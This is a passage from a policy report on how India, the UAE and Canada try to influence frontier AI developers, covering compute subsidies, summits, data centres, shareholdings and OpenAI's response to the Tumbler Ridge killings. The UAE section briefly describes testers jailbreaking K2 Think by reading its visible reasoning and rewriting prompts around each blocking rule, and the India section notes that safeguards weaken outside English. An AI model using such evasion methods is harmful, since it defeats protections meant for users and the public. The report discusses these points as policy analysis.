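Even at these prices, the suppliers lack customers. By July 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That would use the first round's chips for about three weeks, though it is unclear whether the total includes the chips lent to model builders. In October an official admitted that there was "not enough uptake" in India, and the government planned to let suppliers sell computing abroad at commercial rates. The government is nevertheless buying five years of time on another 10,000 chips. India may now have a greater shortage of teams that can train large models than of chips.

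The government has chosen 12 start-ups to build 20 models, 12 large and eight small. The models include a speech model from Gnani and a video generator called Varya. The latest release, on 26 November, was Chariot-1, a family of models from Chariot Artificial Intelligence (IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026)).

### Sarvam, BharatGen and the demand for Chinese models

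Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, is the best known of the 12. Investors valued it at $1.5 billion in April 2026. It has trained models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from scratch in India (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*). Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 27 times as many parameters as the larger of these. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, but a difference that large usually matters.

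Vivek Raghavan, one of Sarvam's founders, wants voice models that are native to Indian languages. In Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), he says that almost 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language. India has 22 official languages, and hundreds of millions of Indians still use basic phones. BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, also builds multilingual models. According to Chatham House, India's national strategy also concentrates on linguistic diversity, along with healthcare and agriculture.

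The models that Sarvam and BharatGen have released are therefore designed for Indian languages and public services rather than to reach the frontier. Sarvam plans a more ambitious model next, with a trillion parameters, for coding, cybersecurity, biological molecules and 3D printing. It would still be about a third of Kimi's size.

A government official claimed in November that some domestic models had reached "up to 80 per cent" of the capacity of leading frontier models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The official named no test, and a model could score 80% as high as Claude on an easy exam but still fail at most of the work people pay Claude to do.

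Sarvam's customers provide better evidence. In November the company opened Token Factory, a service that runs its own model alongside open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai on chips in India. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) reports that Sarvam already processes over 450 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day with one DeepSeek model. Indian businesses evidently want a cheap, capable model and don't much mind that a Chinese company trained it.

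Critics asked why Sarvam, which had received subsidised chips to make India independent, was selling Chinese AI. Its founders answered that private investors had paid for the chips behind Token Factory, and that customers' data stayed in India. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reported that the government accepted this and denied that Sarvam had misused its support. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame government policy more than the company. They argue that the state has picked champions without building an industry around them.

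Token Factory may give India more bargaining power than Sarvam's own models do. If the United States cut off Claude and ChatGPT, Indian companies could move to DeepSeek or Kimi on servers that Washington could not switch off. Sarvam's daily volume on the DeepSeek model alone would give 100 million people 4,500 tokens each, although software agents use far more than people do. This alternative comes from Chinese developers' decision to publish their weights and Sarvam's skill at running them, and it would exist even if Sarvam had never trained a model.

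### Many users and little revenue

In early November 2026 Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, said that India had overtaken the United States in weekly ChatGPT users. He gave no total but said the number had doubled since January (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). OpenAI had announced more than 100 million weekly users in India in February, so the figure may now be around 200 million. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that India is also Anthropic's second-largest market.

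Most of these people pay little or nothing. Singh described how hard it is to turn users into subscribers. *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a plan in 2025 that costs less than $5 a month, then gave a free year of it to Indians who signed up from 4 November. The first free years have just run out, so OpenAI will soon learn how many of these users will pay. For now, India probably matters more to the company's growth than to its income.

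Developers are also putting money and staff into India. OpenAI will be the first customer of a data centre business owned by Tata Consultancy Services, starting at 100 megawatts and possibly growing to a gigawatt. Google has announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft has committed $17.5 billion. Anthropic has an office in Bengaluru. OpenAI has one in New Delhi and plans to open others in Bengaluru and Mumbai, according to 凤凰网's *印度ChatGPT周活跃用户超美国，登顶全球最大市场* (2026).

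Like South Korea, India could bargain with land, electricity and permits for data centres, but it has mostly used them to attract investment. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describes a long tax holiday for cloud companies that use Indian infrastructure. Many states add cheap land and electricity. There is no sign that any of them asked for early access to models or safety tests in return.

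### Would a threat to restrict access be credible?

In June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, India banned TikTok, which had about 200 million Indian users, and dozens of other Chinese apps. OpenAI therefore could not assume that its popularity in India would protect it from a ban.

A ban on American AI would hurt India much more than its TikTok ban did. TikTok's users wanted entertainment and could get it from Instagram or YouTube. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* that ChatGPT has more student users in India than in any other country, and that OpenAI is supplying over 100,000 licences to institutions such as the medical college AIIMS New Delhi. Indian software firms compete for foreign clients, who could switch to rivals that could still use the best models. Tata would lose OpenAI as a data-centre tenant. Washington might also retaliate,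 and India needs American chips. During the February summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, and it would be reluctant to risk its place there.

A threat against a single company is easier to believe. If India restricted only ChatGPT, people could switch to Gemini, and OpenAI would lose its largest group of users. A smaller demand might work even better. OpenAI expects to announce a link with UPI, the payment system Indians use for everyday transfers, and regulators could require proof that ChatGPT resists fraud in Hindi and Tamil before they allow it to move money. OpenAI would have a good reason to agree, and nobody in India would lose a service they already had. But this condition would affect only one feature in one country and would not give India a say in when OpenAI releases its next model.

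The June order against Anthropic shows another limit. Although India was Anthropic's second-largest market, Indian customers regained access to Fable on the same day as everyone else. The size of the market gave Anthropic a reason to want their access restored, but the US government made the decision.

### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. About 600,000 people attended, along with 22 heads of state or government. India had secured the summit a year earlier in Paris, before Sarvam trained its current models, so those models cannot be the reason India became the host.

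Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in each summit's declaration.

| Summit | References to AI safety | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

The New Delhi declaration requires no strict tests, even under the name of "security" or "trust". It favours voluntary measures by industry and is not binding. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed it, as did China and Russia. They probably found it easier to sign because it committed them to so little. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, used the summit to reject central oversight of AI and to recommend that countries build on American technology.

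Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security "in the corridors", but that the official outcome included neither subject.

### Two promises from developers

On 19 February, India announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which 13 developers signed. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among them, along with four Indian developers: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket.

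The first commitment is to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is to improve the testing of models in under-represented languages and cultures. Both are voluntary, and neither requires developers to report accidents or let outsiders test models before release.

OpenAI has since published data that fits the first commitment. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) uses aggregated records to show how often people use ChatGPT and for what. But OpenAI had already published a large study of ChatGPT use in September 2025, and Anthropic had begun a similar series in February 2025. The commitment mostly describes what these two companies were already doing, though it may have more effect on signatories that had published less.

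*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the second commitment as the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy by language specialists. Developers also had a commercial reason to accept it. Singh of OpenAI says the company's real focus in India is on Hindi and regional languages, because most of the country does not use English as its main language. The Indian signatories stood to benefit too, because tests in Indian languages would show their models at their best.

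The clearest response so far is the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a July paper from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It cites the New Delhi commitments and advises developers on how to test, in languages other than English, whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends using native speakers who also know the technical field, because translated English tests can miss local dangers. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, to find out whether a failure comes from the model's training or from its filters. The paper contains no developer's results, so it is better evidence that the industry is paying attention to the problem than that developers have changed what they do.

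### Does multilingual testing count as safety influence?

Better multilingual testing would count as safety influence if India had caused it. The Forum's paper reports that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and cites evidence that safeguards can weaken in other languages. Better testing could also matter well beyond India, because an attacker in any country could use a translation tool to get around a biological weapons filter that works in English but not in Telugu.

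Singapore's safety institute led a joint exercise of this kind with officials and institutes from eight other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan and Kenya. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and checked safeguards against five kinds of harm. Protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest, especially outside English. The testers also compared human experts' grades of the answers with an AI model's grades. The two differed most in Japanese and Telugu, so a developer that relied on AI grading could have misjudged how safe its model was for Telugu speakers.

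Telugu is an Indian language with more than 80 million speakers, yet India is not among the participants that the Forum names. The exercise also took place before the New Delhi summit. This weakens India's claim to have put the subject on developers' agenda, although getting 13 of them to sign a commitment probably made the subject a higher priority. The evidence of Indian influence would be stronger if a developer published results for Hindi or Telugu and described a safeguard it had repaired because of them.

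Unlike the access that Britain's institute gets, multilingual testing gives the White House little reason to object. It reveals no model to a foreign government before American agencies have seen it, and it helps American companies sell more. India could therefore expect to keep this gain in a dispute, though partly because it asks developers to do little that they would not want to do anyway.

India also has a safety institute, which the government announced in January 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies. It is unclear whether any developer gives it models before release. Anthropic did not list it among the testers for Fable 5, so it probably did not get early access to that model.

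### Development first, or a say over imported risks

Many Indian officials and researchers would say that catastrophic risk is the wrong measure of success. Nidhi Singh, who introduces the Carnegie India collection, argues that spreading AI's benefits is a legitimate aim of international cooperation and need not wait until countries settle safety questions. A government with few AI specialists may do more good by having them help get reliable advice to farmers than by sending them to discuss superintelligence.

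Reliable advice is partly a safety problem. Charukeshi Bhatt, another contributor, warns that a model with little training in a language can give fluent answers that carry over assumptions from elsewhere. A farmer who cannot check an answer about local conditions may lose a crop. On this view, India got what it most needed in New Delhi, and it matters little that the word "safety" was missing.

The opposing argument is that India will bear the large risks whatever it prioritises. Konark Bhandari, in the same collection, reports a warning that countries like India could suffer AI's harms, get few of its benefits and face adversaries armed with frontier models. India is unusually exposed because so much of daily life depends on a few digital systems, including UPI and the national identity scheme, Aadhaar. An attacker with a model like Mythos could do enormous damage there. People in San Francisco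 and Washington decide who gets such a model and with what safeguards.

Bhandari proposes making India hard to replace in the computer hardware supply chain, for instance by packaging and testing processors. That would take years and might still give India no say over safety. If India has no realistic way to influence frontier developers, concentrating on development is sensible even if the risks are as serious as Bhandari fears.

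But some safety work would cost little and need no American permission. India's institute could join the next joint exercise and supply native speakers of languages that other institutes cannot test. It could examine the Chinese models that Indian companies already use through Token Factory. It could also test Sarvam's trillion-parameter model before release, since a model built for cybersecurity and biology may pose some of the same dangers as foreign models.

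## The United Arab Emirates: data centres, shareholdings and open models

India attracts American developers mainly with its huge number of users. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has only about 11 million people, but it can offer them money, land and electricity. State-backed investors in Abu Dhabi own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI is due to use a vast data centre there, and local institutions train their own models. If money and computing power can give a country influence over AI safety, the UAE should have some.

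The UAE should also find it easier than most governments to make a unified demand of a developer. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, its national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the AI company leading the data centre project. He also chairs MGX, the investment company that holds the shares.

### Falcon, K2 Think and G42's safety framework

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes Falcon, a family of open-weight models. Falcon 180B led Hugging Face's ranking of open models when it came out in September 2023. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations (estimated by the usual rule of six per parameter per token), less than half the European threshold for systemic risk. TII then turned to smaller models that run on cheaper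 hardware. The largest in its Falcon-H1 series of 2025 has 34 billion parameters, about an eightieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

G42 and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence developed K2 Think, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi models. When they released it in September 2025, they said the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned as well as models 20 times larger. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed this. They found that some test problems had been in the training data, that the comparisons favoured K2 Think, and that it did no better than other models of its size in a fairer test.

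The first K2 Think was also only partly Emirati, because its makers built it on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen and ran it on chips from Cerebras, an American company. G42 had by then promised to cut its links with Chinese companies, but it could download Qwen without dealing with Alibaba. A second version, in January 2026, used the university's own base model, which removed the reliance on Alibaba but not on American chips.

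Neither Falcon nor K2 Think gives the UAE a better fallback than the Chinese model Kimi. They would be worth more if the UAE's promises to Washington kept Chinese models out of its ministries, but even then the ministries could download American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo. Falcon and K2 Think would therefore add very little to the UAE's threat to leave OpenAI in a dispute.

G42 has set a better example of safety practice. G42 and TII were among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. G42 published its framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit deadline, which TII and Mistral missed. The framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, and sets four levels of protection for releasing a model and four for securing its weights. G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the level needed for release, and must pause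 further development if it cannot secure the weights well enough.

Those promises are serious on paper, but G42's models are probably too weak to have triggered them. Within hours of K2 Think's release, the security company Adversa AI got past the model's refusals. The model displayed its reasoning, so the testers could read which rule had blocked each attempt and rewrite the next one to avoid it. There is no sign that an American developer has copied anything from G42's framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs earlier, so if there was any borrowing, G42 probably borrowed from them.

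### American conditions on G42

In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and to run its services on Microsoft's cloud. After working out the terms with the US and UAE governments, the two companies also signed a binding assurance agreement on who could use the technology and how G42 would protect it. Smith later said Microsoft could enforce the agreement in a London court and seek financial penalties.

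The two governments made a larger deal in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus, which G42 would build with American partners under a new agreement between the governments. In return for Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in OpenAI's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

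G42 still needed export licences. It waited six months for the Commerce Department to approve chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* infers from reports of the export agreements that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 leading chips a year.

These conditions deal with real dangers, since a thief who copied a model's weights in Abu Dhabi could run it without any safeguards. But the US government or Microsoft set all the known conditions, and G42 has to meet them. No published term requires OpenAI or Microsoft to test a model, add a safeguard or report an accident at the UAE's request.

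### Who owns and uses Stargate UAE

The campus's first project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI. Khazna, a G42 company, is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. G42 was in "deep discussions" with other American cloud companies about the campus's remaining four gigawatts in late 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

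The site has taken longer than its builders promised. The National (2025) reported in December 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. In November 2026 Epoch AI still listed no working capacity, though it expected the first 200 megawatts in December and the full gigawatt around January 2028. Epoch's latest satellite image of the site was a year old, so some of the chips may already be running.

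The war with Iran has complicated the plans. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reported that by September officials were planning to spread the later phases around the country and considering putting some buildings underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

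A data centre on national soil can make a country look more self-sufficient than it is. In Singh and Sengupta's model of sovereignty, a country's control over AI models rises with its spending on them and with the product of its control over data and its control over computing. This product is weighted by how strongly the two kinds of control reinforce each other, and Singh and Sengupta expect that reinforcement to be strong in the UAE. But the model should count only computing that the country can direct to its own purposes, so a gigawatt of chips that OpenAI uses would add very little to the UAE's control over computing.

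### What would happen if the UAE switched it off

Hosting data centres seems to give a government more direct leverage over a developer than building a national model does, because a government that controls the building and its electricity can shut the site down. If Emirati officials asked OpenAI to delay a dangerous model, OpenAI refused, and G42 shut the site down, the damage to OpenAI would depend on how much of its computing was there.

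| Computing | Capacity in H100 equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's capacity | 1.7 million | December 2025 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | 253,000 | December 2026, projected |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | 2.0 million | Early 2028, projected |
| OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas | 4.2 million | Late 2028, projected |
| OpenAI's site in New Mexico | 5.1 million | Late 2028, projected |

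All of these are Epoch AI's estimates, and the New Mexico figure comes from its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. If OpenAI's capacity has doubled every nine months since December 2025, the first phase in Abu Dhabi would make up about 6% of it. The full gigawatt would equal about a tenth of all the AI computing that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but less than a fifth of the combined capacity of the Abu Dhabi, Texas and New Mexico sites. OpenAI is also building other sites.

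OpenAI could send its customers' requests to other data centres. If those were full, people would get slower answers or lower usage limits for a while. If OpenAI was training a model in Abu Dhabi, it could restart elsewhere from the last saved copy. It has probably already planned for this, because an Iranian missile could shut the site with less warning than the Emirati government would give.

A 6% loss of computing would still hurt OpenAI, because developers are short of it and OpenAI would struggle to rent another 253,000 H100 equivalents at short notice. It might have more to lose by 2028, especially if the American sites ran late. Hosting therefore gives the UAE some leverage, but using it would harm the country much more than it would harm OpenAI.

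G42 would have billions of dollars' worth of chips sitting idle and losing value. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first phase at $7.6 billion and of the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion. Abu Dhabi's government would suffer too. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials there have begun using OpenAI's models, on chips inside the UAE, to check food imports against local rules. Under a five-year deal from November 2026, a G42 subsidiary will also help OpenAI supply Emirati companies, schools and public bodies.

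The American response would be worse. If a Grace Blackwell chip equals two and a half H100s, the first 200 megawatts need about 100,000 Grace Blackwells, a full year of the reported allowance. G42's licence of November 2025 would cover about a third of that. The UAE would need many more chips to fill the remaining 800 megawatts, and more still for the rest of the campus, and Washington could stop approving them. In *The myth of AI independence*, Snow puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at roughly 90% and notes that its only serious rival, AMD, is also American. The UAE could turn to Chinese suppliers, but that would break its bargain with Washington during a conflict in which it depends on American forces. Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, is close to the Stargate site.

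The UAE could more believably threaten to offer the next phase to another company unless OpenAI agreed to some modest safety measure. OpenAI would lose future growth instead of working chips, and the UAE would lose very little, because landlords can find other tenants. Epoch AI reports that in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI dropped a planned expansion and Microsoft took the site next door. The full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so officials have good reason to be selective about who gets it.

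OpenAI has alternative sites in Texas and New Mexico, so it would probably agree only to small concessions. If the UAE asked to test new models before release, the White House might well object, as it did in September when Britain's institute had that access. Hosting data centres gives the UAE a better chance of negotiating prices, jobs and local services than of delaying a model's release.

### Shares without a known say

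G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, launched MGX in 2024. MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round and had already added to its original OpenAI investment four times (Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026)). Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that MGX also co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round. MGX invested in Anthropic again in May.

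Anthropic's structure gives such investors very little power. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to list its shares on the stock market, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. The seven founders together control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, and strategic business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares.

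MGX's exact stake is not public, but its target of more than $100 billion in assets suggests a limit. If it invested $100 billion in Anthropic at the May valuation of $965 billion, it would own about a tenth of the company and cast roughly 5% of the votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one exception, in which the founders' special share follows the ordinary shareholders' vote if most of the founders cannot agree. Even then, the trust would choose most of the directors.

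Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its non-profit foundation, not its investors, appoints the board of the company that sells ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports that MGX also took part in xAI's last funding round before xAI merged with SpaceX. However, Elon Musk controls SpaceX.

MGX probably has no board seat at OpenAI or Anthropic. EnterpriseAM noted that it was unclear whether MGX's investments came with any, and none has become public at either developer, though MGX's chief strategy and safety officer did join the board of TikTok's American business when MGX bought 15% of it in January 2026. Microsoft, by contrast, got a board seat at G42 with its $1.5 billion investment.

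Investors can have influence without votes if a company expects to need their money again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned staff about this in a message that *Wired* published in July 2025. He wanted access to Gulf capital, which Anthropic had earlier refused on national security and moral grounds, but thought the prospect of future investment could give the investors "soft power". His warning is good evidence that investors can gain influence this way, though he was worried about authoritarian governments gaining leverage, not about a government asking for stricter tests.

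That soft power is probably weaker now. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It will need far more, because it has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, but a listed company can raise money from many investors besides MGX. GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund that co-led the May round, lists more than a dozen other significant investors, including MGX and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor.

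OpenAI may be more open to persuasion. Gulf funds have reportedly discussed joining a new funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*), which could pay for around half of OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026. An investor providing much of that money could reasonably ask for outside testing or prompt reports of accidents. No safety condition on any of MGX's investments has become public.

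### Demands the UAE has not made

There is no public example of the UAE asking a frontier developer to change how it tests, safeguards or releases a model. The four agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 cover government services, investment, energy and the spread of its models. The permit project has safeguards: officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. These safeguards govern how Abu Dhabi uses the model and do not affect OpenAI's own testing. The UAE was also not among the first nine countries to sign the Paris Call, though neighbouring Bahrain was.

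The government may have made requests in private, but it has had other priorities. It wants an economy that relies less on oil, and Chatham House says it has used the rivalry between the United States and China to win investment. It got chips by siding with the United States, but gave up much of its ability to play the two countries off against each other. A public quarrel over safety would put the chips at risk.

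If the UAE did gain more influence, it might not use it to make AI safer. Chatham House observes that non-democratic governments worry about how foreign models' statements could affect the stability of their regimes. A ruling family could use its leverage to get developers to stop their chatbots from criticising the government. Such pressure would change developers' conduct without reducing anyone's risk of a cyberattack.

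MGX made its second investment of the year in Anthropic weeks before the June order against the company. The UAE did not publicly seek an exemption. The shareholding did not get Emirati users earlier access to Fable, which they regained on 1 July with everyone else. The order provides no evidence on the value of hosting data centres, because Stargate UAE was not yet working and its intended user was OpenAI.

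Hosting data centres might not protect the UAE in a future cut-off either. Lawyers doubted that letting someone abroad use a model on an American server counts as an export. But to run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to send the weights there, which looks much more like an ordinary export. Washington would therefore have a stronger legal basis for ordering OpenAI to withdraw the model, which would leave the UAE with the chips but no right to run the model on them.

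## Canada: a domestic developer and pressure on OpenAI

The UAE has put large sums into American developers without publicly asking them for anything on safety. Canada's ministers made a safety request to OpenAI in February 2026, and the company agreed within two days. Canada has a domestic developer, Cohere, and a safety institute, so the episode may show whether either made OpenAI more willing to act.

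### Cohere and its German merger

Cohere, based in Toronto, sells language models to companies and governments rather than to the public. Customers can run its Command models on their own computers, which suits banks and ministries that don't want to send their data elsewhere. 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $240 million.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* treats Canada and France as borderline cases because Cohere and Mistral both train general-purpose models. But by outside estimates, neither company had used as many as 10²⁶ operations to train a model by July 2026. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough computing power to perform that many in about two days. Cohere also has little commercial reason to build frontier models, since customers who want to run a model on a few machines can't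 use one that needs a data centre.

On 16 September 2026 Cohere signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German developer. If regulators approve, the combined company will keep the name Cohere, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to Cohere. The deal is reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, plans to invest €500 million and supply computing.

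Schwarz is building a data centre in Germany for up to 100,000 AI chips. If these were as powerful as the chips in Mistral's cluster, the site would have about 15% of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Cohere will have to share the site with Schwarz's other customers. The merger will not add a second frontier team, because Aleph Alpha has moved from building frontier models to making software that helps organisations use AI.

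### Public money and the safety institute

Canada's 2024 budget promised C$2 billion for AI computing. That December the government awarded Cohere up to C$240 million (about $170 million) towards computing in a new Canadian data centre. A consortium with Canadian government backing may invest another $3 billion in the company, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026). That would equal 6% of OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026. It is unclear how much would be public money.

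Testing gets far less funding. The government opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, a little more than a quarter of what the predecessor of Britain's AISI started with. Like nearly all such bodies, the Canadian institute has no power to act on what it finds, and no frontier developer has publicly credited it with a change to a safeguard. Yoshua Bengio and many other leading researchers work in Canada, so the institute is more likely to be held back by its budget and its access to models than by a lack of expertise.

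### What ministers asked of OpenAI

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia for violent content. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but the company did not tell the police. The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI failed to detect. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Canadians learned of the ban from a *Wall Street Journal* report, which OpenAI confirmed, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

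Evan Solomon, the AI minister, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, where they met him and three other ministers on 24 February. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) reports that Solomon was disappointed because the company had brought no "substantial new safety protocols". Sean Fraser, the justice minister, expected OpenAI to make changes and said the government would regulate if it did not.

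O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, replied to Solomon by letter two days later. She wrote that in 2025 the company had seen no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for calling the police. She said OpenAI would have referred the account under its newer criteria, which no longer require a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack. The letter also made several promises.

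| Change | When OpenAI decided on it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| More flexible criteria for telling police, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts | "Several months" before the letter | Apparently everywhere |
| Direct contact points for Canadian police | After the ministers asked | Canada |
| Further work on the criteria with Canadian officials and experts | After the meeting | Unclear |
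| Directing distressed users to local help | An expansion of an earlier commitment | Wherever OpenAI knows the user's location |
| Better detection of banned users who return | After OpenAI found the second account | Apparently everywhere |

Solomon later spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and announced a more demanding promise, that OpenAI would review cases it had already flagged and report any that met its new standard to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). A company spokesperson confirmed the conversation but not the promise, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. It is unclear how many accounts OpenAI has since referred to the RCMP.

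### What moved OpenAI

Canada probably did not cause the most important change, the looser criteria. OpenAI said it made that change several months before the meeting, but it did not answer Global News's request for the exact date before the story appeared. American families had been suing OpenAI since August 2025 over ChatGPT's conversations with people in crisis, which gave the company a reason to rethink how it handled dangerous conversations before any Canadian minister got involved.

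The police contact points are much easier to attribute to Canadian pressure. In its letter, OpenAI promised them "per the request of the Ministers", and developers rarely credit a foreign government so plainly. The promise also matches the request and came two days after it. OpenAI might have offered something similar without being asked, to show that it was taking the case seriously, but this is still one of the clearest examples of a middle power changing a frontier developer's conduct.

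Cohere probably did not help Canada put pressure on OpenAI. It has no mass-market rival to ChatGPT, so Canadians who were angry with OpenAI would have switched to Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Cohere also could not have set an example in reporting dangerous users, because it cannot routinely monitor how people use a model on a customer's own computers. The safety institute's usual work was not relevant either. Its testers could have measured whether ChatGPT would help someone plan violence, but the failure was in how OpenAI's staff responded after the system correctly flagged the account. O'Leary's letter mentions neither Cohere nor the institute.

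That leaves the threat of legislation and public anger, which are hard to separate because ministers would probably not have made the threat without the anger. British Columbia is a partial comparison, since it has no safety institute and cannot pass a federal law. Its premier, David Eby, still said that Altman had agreed to meet him too, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. Altman apologised in April for the failure to alert police, days before victims and their families sued him and the company in California, as Narcity's *Tumbler Ridge families sue Altman and OpenAI* reports. Public anger was evidently enough to get a meeting and an apology. The threat of a law may explain why OpenAI went from expressing general regret to listing commitments within two days.

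### The records OpenAI has not handed over

OpenAI has been much less cooperative about its records. In February the province's privacy commissioner asked for information about the company's policies and its chatbot's conversations with the attacker. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the documents. By the end of October OpenAI was challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

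The provincial government also asked for the chat records, and OpenAI refused. On 21 September British Columbia announced that it had sued the company in a federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges, in a claim not yet tested in court, that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders overruled them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). A week earlier OpenAI had asked for dozens of the families' claims to be dismissed, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia, partly because courts there could more easily compel evidence from local witnesses.

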